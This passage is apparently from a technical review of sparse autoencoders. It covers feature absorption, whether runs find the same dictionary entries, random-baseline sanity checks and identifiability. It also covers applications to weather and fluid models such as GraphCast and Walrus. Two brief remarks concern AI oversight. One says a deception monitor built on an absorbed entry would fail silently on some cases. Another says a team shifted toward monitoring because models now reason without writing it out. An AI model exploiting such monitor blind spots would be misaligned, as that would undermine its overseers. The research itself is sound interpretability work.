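They compared entries and probes on the remaining words by F1 score, which combines the share of S words that an entry catches with the share of its activations that are correct. An entry in layer 3 scored 0.81 for "starts with S", the score it would get if, for example, it caught 70% of the S words and 96% of its activations were correct. No dictionary matched the probes. Letter entries were rarely wrong but missed many words when few entries were active per word, and they caught more words but had more false activations when many were active.

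One of the words that the S entry missed was "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Another entry, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S entry's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S entry was on other words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S entry did on those words.

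Chanin and colleagues tested which entry mattered for the answer by setting entries to zero one at a time and measuring the change in the model's preference for the right letter. The "short" entry had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They use the term absorption for cases where a specific entry takes over part of a general feature and the general entry doesn't activate.

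The mismatch here is in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The layer still contains a direction for "starts with S", which a linear probe can find.

### Why "short" loses its first letter

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the layer has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", each of length 1. Along these two directions, the word "snake" has the values (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary can describe "short" exactly in two ways:

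| Dictionary | Active entries for "short" | Total activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Letter folded into the word | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

In the second dictionary, the "short" entry points along (0.71, 0.71), so activating it at 1.41 gives (1, 1). This lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ every time the word occurs. Under TopK, it frees one of the k places for another entry.

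The encoder also has to keep the S entry at 0 on "short", which it can do by subtracting the second value from the first before applying ReLU. This gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The S entry's decoder direction is still "starts with S", but its encoder now detects "starts with S and is not 'short'". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights removes absorption in small simulations. That makes sense, because an entry that uses one direction for both can't exclude "short" in the encoder while keeping "starts with S" in the decoder. The post also reports absorption when the two features usually, but not always, occurred together, depending on the strength of the penalty.

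Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four dictionary entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned a separate entry for each. When they made one feature occur only with a more common one, the rarer feature's entry absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's entry stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training objective in this case.

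### Splitting and absorption in hundreds of dictionaries

Splitting is a milder problem, where several entries divide a concept between them. One dictionary had an entry for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". This does little harm, since both entries are easy to recognise and someone may want the distinction. Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by training a probe on the best entry, then the best two, and so on. If adding an entry raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the split.

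To measure absorption, they took words that the original probe classified correctly but for which all the split entries were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other entry affected the answer much more than the rest and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including several hundred for Gemma and some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. This fits the calculation above, because a larger dictionary has room for more single-word entries that can absorb the letter. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases where several entries share the absorbed feature or the letter entry is only weakened.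 It also can't be used after layer 17, by which point Gemma has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt.

Absorption is hard to notice when inspecting an entry the usual way, by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts would all contain words beginning with S. Someone using a similar entry to monitor a model for deception would get no warning of the cases in which it fails to activate.

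### Training the same dictionary twice

First letters are unusual because researchers know the correct answers. For other features, they can at least check whether a second training run finds the same dictionary entries.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired the entries one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

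Two runs with different random starts shared only 42% of their dictionary entries. Chance can't explain these matches, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. About 35% of the entries in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of eight others. Two runs of a 131,000-entry dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their entries.

The unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to unrelated word fragments. A single dictionary therefore misses features that another run would find.

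The overlap between dictionaries rose with longer training and fell as the dictionaries grew. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than those with TopK, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Dictionaries can also agree because of how they were trained rather than because of the model. One study had matched entries across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but the dictionaries' creators told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every dictionary from the same random seed.

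Perfect agreement between runs would not rule out absorption either. Absorbing "starts with S" into "short" lowers the training objective whatever the starting weights, so the same error could appear in every run.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a dictionary scores when it can hardly learn anything. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 dictionary entries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first fixed the entries' directions at random values, the second kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction above 0.8, and the third fixed the encoder weights at random values.

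In one test, they tried to use entries to edit facts by replacing some of the activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table gives the editing scores for a BatchTopK design and the variance explained by another design, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
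|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In another test, one language model described each entry from examples, and a second used the description to predict which new texts would activate the entry. Predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the one kept near its random start. When the task was to detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, with the single best entry, fixed random directions and trained ones both reached 70%, where guessing gives 50%. As with the correlation scores for image factors, choosing the best of many thousands of candidates produces some good matches by luck.

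However, the version whose directions stay "near their random start" could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The versions with fully fixed parts are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, though even they had one half that could learn. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A readable description or a successful edit is weak evidence that an entry is one of the network's own features, unless the result clearly beats such baselines.

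### Recovering planted features

Researchers can also build artificial activations from features they have chosen, then test whether an autoencoder finds those features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of entries as there were directions.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction errors could not be used to tell which dictionary was better.

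The ranking of designs doesn't carry over to other artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used data with between 3,072 and 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones for the smallest set and 0.18 for the largest.

Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder was at fault, because it estimates all the activations in one step and errors in those estimates distort the directions that the decoder learns. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches in many small steps for the best sparse set of activations, and only then updates the directions. It recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. On real vision and language models, where nobody knows the true features,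 the directions it learned from different random starts agreed 17.6% better than the average for six ordinary methods.

Across methods and settings in the simulations, directions that were more similar between runs also tended to match the planted ones better (a correlation of 0.90). For the activations, the correlation was 0.99. But each feature in these data occurred independently of the others, so the correlations don't show that agreement between runs is a good sign when features form a hierarchy, as "short" and "starts with S" do.

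### When a dictionary is nearly unique

The rotated image factors in an earlier section showed that data alone may not determine the variables. Sparsity helps, but only under further conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two independently trained autoencoders will have nearly the same directions and activations, up to order and sign, if

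- both reconstruct the activations with little error
- the data sample the possible activations densely enough
- entries that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions
- entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The third condition is needed because even a fixed dictionary can describe the same activations in several ways. For example, a dictionary might have three entries in a plane, pointing east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and northeast (0.71, 0.71). The point (2, 1) is then 2 × east + 1 × north, and also 1 × east + 1.41 × northeast. Both descriptions are exact and use two entries, so two encoders with identical dictionaries could activate different entries for the same point.

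Nelson and colleagues rule this out with a requirement on the matrix of directions, D. For some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

must hold for every z that uses only entries active in one or the other of two inputs from the data. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activations, D(z − z′) would be zero, and the left-hand inequality would force z and z′ to be equal. In the example, the codes differ by 1 for east, 1 for north and −1.41 for northeast. The squared length of this difference is 4, but D turns it into zero, so the requirement fails.

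The fourth condition requires each dictionary entry to sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. This excludes a dictionary with separate entries for "short" and "starts with S", because two inputs containing "short" always share the "starts with S" entry too. A dictionary whose "short" entry has absorbed the letter could satisfy the condition, because its "starts with S" entry doesn't activate on "short". The theorem could therefore guarantee that every run learns the absorbed version. Nelson and colleagues explicitly define identifiability as getting the same result each time, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding true features.

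They also changed the autoencoder to meet the conditions better, by allowing negative activations, penalising similar directions among entries likely to be active together, and giving the encoder several steps instead of one. The table shows how much two runs agreed on which entries were active, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
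| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With negative activations and the penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.38 |

On Pythia, the version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may not reach the best solution. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sums of a few features from a list of this size, in which case good training would not help.

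### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view of the disagreement between dictionaries. They assume that a model's representation of each text is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, with directions distinct enough to tell apart. They proved that this list is unique in a strong sense if the features occur in rich enough combinations. No other dictionary can describe the same representations exactly with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active entries for some texts.

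For example, someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks could efficiently describe both with one invented word, "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M. Peng and colleagues proved that a dictionary of size m with low enough error still recovers every feature i whose frequency p_i satisfies

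p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the summed frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Small dictionaries should therefore contain the commonest features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of features it is sure to recover, though in simulations the real number was much higher.

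They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to absorption will return in a large enough dictionary. As an example, the table shows how often the best entry for "starts with a" was active on inputs with three different beginnings.

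| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary has room only for the general "a" feature. The middle one has entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" that each include the direction for "a", so the general entry does not activate for them. The largest has separate entries for "a", "ab", "ap" and "as".

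The largest dictionary was also allowed 128 active entries per text, while the other two were allowed only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. This supports the earlier calculation, in which absorption helps because each active entry is penalized. It also suggests that too strict a limit may do more damage than too small a dictionary.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Paulo and Belrose. In their dictionaries, the most active entries tended to be shared by all nine runs and the rarest tended not to be shared, as the theory predicts. But many fairly common entries were also unshared, and the overlap was low even at sizes where the common features should have settled. The studies also define a match differently, since the 70% figure comes from comparing only decoder directions. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested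 the theory on the internal layers of language models, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, dictionary entries suggest variables that researchers can test with a probe and an intervention, whether or not another training run would have produced the same entries. For example, the entries for lowercase and capital "L" suggested a distinction that nobody had listed among the variables to probe for.

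*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes a similar distinction between four claims that researchers often treat as one: that a method recovers the true features, that people can understand its entries, that the model itself computes with them, and that they are useful for some task. Exploring a model for unknown concepts requires only some of these claims to be true.

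The case for a dictionary is much weaker when researchers can already name the concept. The letter probes outperformed every dictionary in the study by Chanin and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for steering which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. Adding the difference between average activations in two languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with dictionary entries scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

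Some of the groups that did most to develop this kind of analysis have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

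Lindsey attributes the decision partly to difficulty and partly to an urgent need for monitoring, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The decision is therefore better evidence of what the team expects to be useful soon than of whether a complete dictionary of a network's features is possible.

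## Looking for physical variables in weather and fluid models

Researchers could check the letter features because every word has one correct first letter. For the atmosphere, they know the right variables only at small scales. Pressure, temperature, humidity and wind at every point describe its state, and known equations describe much of how that state changes. But forecasters also think in larger units, such as storms, fronts and heatwaves, and nobody has a complete list of the useful ones. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) point out in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* that specialists disagree even about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. Some definitions depend on which fluid travels together, others on how compactly the structure summarises the flow or how predictable it is.

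A weather network could also succeed without using any textbook variable. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the network interpolates between past situations, solves the known equations implicitly, or represents the physics in a new way. Researchers may therefore not know which variables to look for, whereas in the orbit experiments they knew which two descriptions to compare.

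### Sparse features in GraphCast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, receives the state of the global atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It can forecast ten days ahead by using its own predictions as inputs. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. Internally, it covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and updates 512 numbers at each point in each of 16 layers.

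MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 8 of GraphCast, with 4,096 dictionary entries and 32 active at each point. Many of the resulting features had daily or yearly rhythms. Two of them followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. The researchers suggest that the model infers the ice, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. The seasons alone could produce that correlation, because GraphCast receives the time of year and each point's location, and even two smooth yearly cycles that peak a month apart have a correlation of 0.87. A better test would be whether the features also distinguish years with more ice than usual from years with less.

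For extreme weather, they used maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and blocking (stationary high-pressure systems that divert other weather). They trained a separate probe on each feature to predict whether a point was inside a marked area. The table gives the best F1 scores.

| Phenomenon | Best sparse feature | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
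| Tropical cyclones | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Atmospheric rivers | above 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blocking | 0.1 | not given |

An F1 of 0.48 is far above chance, since only about one point in 10,000 was inside a cyclone. The feature followed individual storms in all the major ocean basins. A single neuron detected atmospheric rivers better than one of the dictionaries did, perhaps because these rivers are closely related to the amount of water vapour.

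Single neurons are a weak baseline for cyclones, though. Low pressure and strong winds are already in GraphCast's input, so a simple rule applied to the input might find many of the same storms. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a cyclone feature might only detect strong rotation of the air at certain latitudes.

They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, so those rhythms alone are not evidence of learning. The most active features from the random network mainly marked particular regions, while those from the trained network looked more like weather. They made this comparison by eye, and a cyclone score for the untrained network would be more informative. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders for language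 models with random weights often score about as well as those for trained models.

### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, which hit the United States in 2021. If h is the activation at a mesh point, z the feature's strength there and w its direction, the edited activation is

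h′ = h + γzw

With γ = 0.1, for example, the feature is 10% stronger wherever it is active. They repeated the edit at each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast, with values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. As γ increased, Ida's winds strengthened and its central pressure fell. The storm kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land at every value except the largest, which made it grow without limit.

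They then checked the edited forecasts against physical constraints. Two of these apply nearly everywhere: air must not appear or vanish, and the pressure at each height must roughly support the weight of the air above. A third applies around the eye of a storm:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye, with f = 0.00007 per second, the right-hand side is 0.0535 for a wind of 50 metres per second and 0.0762 for a wind of 60 metres per second. A wind that is 20% faster therefore requires a pressure surface that is 42% steeper. This balance would have failed if the edit had only strengthened the winds, but it held well for moderate values of γ.

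The edit would have counted against the cyclone feature if it had done nothing, changed the weather mainly in places without a storm, or changed the winds but not the pressure. It did fail at γ = 0.5, where it produced a runaway storm. The low score for blocking also meant that one of the phenomena chosen in advance was not found.

The balance could also come from later layers correcting the state after the edit, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge. Beylich and colleagues' work makes this more plausible. They learned a linear map plus a constant from each layer of three weather models to its final layer, then used the model's own decoder to turn the output into a weather map. In GraphCast, winds and pressure at scales above about 1,000 km were close to balance from the start. At smaller scales, the imbalance shrank by about 30% as more layers were included. A hurricane's core belongs to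 these smaller scales, so the eight layers after the edit may restore some of its balance. The editing result is therefore good evidence that the feature controls storm strength, but weaker evidence that it encodes the relation between wind and pressure.

### One cyclone, several features

Both the cyclone score and the edit relied on a single dictionary. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with records of 205 cyclones. All five dictionaries for layer 8 contained a feature that followed cyclone positions, but the best F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across them. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched a storm's position was not the one that best matched the shape of its pressure field.

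They also measured how widely each property was spread over the dictionary. If p_i is feature i's share of the total score for a property, the effective number of features is 1/Σp_i², which equals 4 when four features contribute equally. In the main dictionary, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure is probably too high, because a feature with a constant, moderate activation can score well on their intensity measure without following changes in intensity.

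From layer 8 onward, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours later more closely than its current position. A researcher who compares a deep layer only with present weather could therefore underestimate how well its features match physical variables. Liu and colleagues stress that none of these correlations shows that GraphCast uses the features.

### A fluid model with unclear features

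In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) had much less success with Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion weights trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. They studied its predictions of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. The equations for shear flow are fully known, so only the choice of large-scale variables is uncertain.

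Their autoencoder had 22,528 features, too many to inspect individually, so they ranked them by how well they followed enstrophy. This is the square of the local rotation rate, added up over the whole fluid:

enstrophy = ∫ ω² dx

For each time step, they summed a feature's activation over the fluid and computed the rank correlation between this sum and enstrophy. In the reference simulation, the best feature reached 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. But about 10% of features passed this threshold according to the main text, or 6% according to a figure caption, so passing it is only weak evidence that a particular feature tracks enstrophy. In a second ranking, apparently by correlation with the rate at which enstrophy changes, the best feature reached 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48.

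The threshold of 0.30 is probably too low. Enstrophy can only fall in an unforced two-dimensional flow, so any feature that fades steadily during the simulation will correlate strongly with it, whatever the feature encodes. Shuffling doesn't correct for this shared trend because it destroys the trend.

Maps of the best features were also hard to interpret. Some features were active on one side of the boundary between two layers of fluid. At an early time step, the top ten features looked very similar in two different simulations, but a few steps later they no longer did. Features also did not respond consistently to vortices of similar shape.

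Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that Walrus may blur the flow, leaving less structure to represent, or may spread the remaining structure over many weakly active features. Blurring that builds up over time doesn't fit their set-up well, because they gave Walrus the true simulated flow at every step. They also note that the problem could lie in the autoencoder, the choice of a single layer or the ranking. Their study shows that a high correlation with one physical quantity is not enough to identify a feature. It can't show that Walrus lacks physical variables, because the search was guided only by enstrophy and included no intervention.

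### Steering a physics model

Comparing flows with a known difference gave clearer results in the same model. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, averaged Walrus's activations over shear flows with vortices and over smooth flows, then subtracted the smooth average from the vortex average. During new predictions, they changed the activations in the last of the 40 blocks before the decoder by a multiple of this difference. Subtracting it removed vortices, and adding it when the flow was smooth created them.

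Creating vortices is the more demanding test because Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, and an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a smooth flow smooth. The same method produced one direction that blurred or sharpened the boundaries between fluids and another that made vortices form earlier or later.

The vortex direction also worked in other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, it added rotating structures where vortices would be expected. In a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract concept of rotation. A simpler possibility is that the direction produces a visual pattern that vortices and chemical spirals share.

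Successful steering shows that the direction can affect Walrus's output, but not that Walrus uses the concept. The direction also came from a natural difference between two groups of flows, unlike a parasite feature. However, those groups may differ in more than their vortices, and the edit came so late that little of the network's computation remained. If Walrus normally uses the direction, removing it from ordinary runs should disrupt vortices more than removing a random direction, as in the test of Llama's carry.

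The edits also had side effects. When the edit kept a separate value for each location, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. Averaging the direction over all locations removed this inversion. Flows far from forming vortices needed such strong edits that their velocity and pressure became unphysical. Fear and colleagues judged most of these effects from pictures and leave open whether Walrus simulates a new flow or only changes its appearance. Shear flow can be checked numerically. Because the fluid can't be compressed, ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y must remain zero, where u and v are the horizontal and vertical velocities. The GraphCast experiment is more convincing because it included checks of this kind.

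### What a random dictionary can achieve

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) examines models that summarise a year of satellite images as a list of numbers for every 10-metre square of land. One of these models, AlphaEarth, uses 64 numbers. The paper compares both these 64 numbers and the features of an autoencoder with 1,024 entries to 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland.

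They counted a feature as aligned with a group if it could separate one of the group's classes from other land with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A typical AlphaEarth number was aligned with 12 groups, while 88% of the sparse features were aligned with at most one. This is weak evidence of success, because 80% were aligned with none, and a dictionary with fixed random directions did slightly better, with 89% aligned with at most one.

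Sparsity explains this result. If a feature is active on a share q of a class and never elsewhere, its score is 0.5 + q/2, so it needs to be active on at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of all land. Most features therefore match no group, and few can match several, even if the dictionary has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues had found similar problems with scores for language models. Training did improve the reconstruction of AlphaEarth, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%.

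Nearby places usually have similar climates, so any feature limited to one part of the world will appear to match a climate zone. Some features seemed to divide forests into natural types, and for one of them, 80% of the areas where it was most active had a tropical rainforest climate. But when Benson and colleagues divided forest areas into random compact regions, those regions matched climate maps about as well as the features did.

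### Finding concepts without their labels

Researchers can test whether sparse features can reveal unknown concepts by withholding known ones. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs rather than weather data in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on DINOv3's activations without labels, then searched for features that matched labelled objects in another set of pictures. They counted an object class as found if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3 (1 is perfect).

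A basic sparse autoencoder found 26.4% of the classes, and the best version found 57.6%. Principal components found 7.9%, but they offered far fewer candidates. Clustering the activations into as many groups as the autoencoder had features found only 2.6%, so the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the gain. On fish, the autoencoders found common body parts more reliably than rare ones, which is a drawback for discovering anything unusual.

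In these tests, the researchers still used labels to pick the feature. A test on butterflies came closer to real discovery. Using only the species names, the researchers ranked features by how well they separated pairs of species that mimic each other. For all three pairs, the top feature corresponded to a wing trait that biologists already used to tell the species apart. Depending on the pair, three to five of the top five features corresponded to such traits. The expert who judged the features already knew the traits, so this was rediscovery, as Beattie and colleagues emphasise.

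### Four checks

These studies suggest a procedure for systems without a complete list of variables. Researchers choose candidate variables and a measure of success before looking at the features. They compare the features with the raw inputs and with an untrained network to see what the data and the method provide by themselves. They then edit a feature during a run and check whether the response obeys physical constraints that the edit did not impose.

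| Study | Candidates chosen beforehand | Baselines | Intervention | Physical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | Cyclones, rivers, blocking | Neurons; untrained network, by eye | Yes | Measured |
| Rosenfeld and Sonnewald | Enstrophy | Shuffled values | No | No |
| Fear and colleagues | Vortices, diffusion, speed | Unedited runs | Yes | Mostly by eye |
| Benson and colleagues | 20 concept groups | Raw numbers; random dictionary | No | No |

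A strong claim about what a network has learned needs comparisons with both a random dictionary and an untrained network. If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the score doesn't depend on the directions the autoencoder learned. If an untrained network gives the same result, the structure may come from the input data or the network's design.

### Discovery or artefact?

A feature that matches none of the candidates could be an unnamed variable or a by-product of the network's design. Some GraphCast features follow its mesh, which has extra long-range connections at some points. In two other weather models, Beylich and colleagues saw checkerboards and patches in the layer-by-layer changes to the forecast, probably because those models process the map in tiles. Someone looking only at average activity could mistake such a pattern for geography. A pattern caused by the design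 should change or disappear in a model with a different mesh or tile size, whereas a property of the atmosphere should remain.

The type of autoencoder can also determine which variables researchers find. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) gave each feature of an autoencoder its own learned activation curve and applied the autoencoder to a weather model called SONNY. One feature was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. The closest feature from an ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East, although both autoencoders located a typhoon to within three degrees. The ordinary autoencoder may have missed a real variable, or the more flexible one may have produced a feature that happened to fit this event. Testing more random seeds and heatwaves from other years would help show which explanation is right.

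A recurring feature might still be just a combination of familiar quantities, such as pressure and the time of year. As with measuring headroom in scGPT, researchers should check whether the feature improves predictions of later weather once those quantities are known. If the feature does improve them, researchers can look for a formula that calculates it from ordinary weather measurements and test that formula on independent observations. The formula could reveal something about the atmosphere even if GraphCast never uses the feature. None of these studies has yet found and tested such a formula for an unnamed feature.
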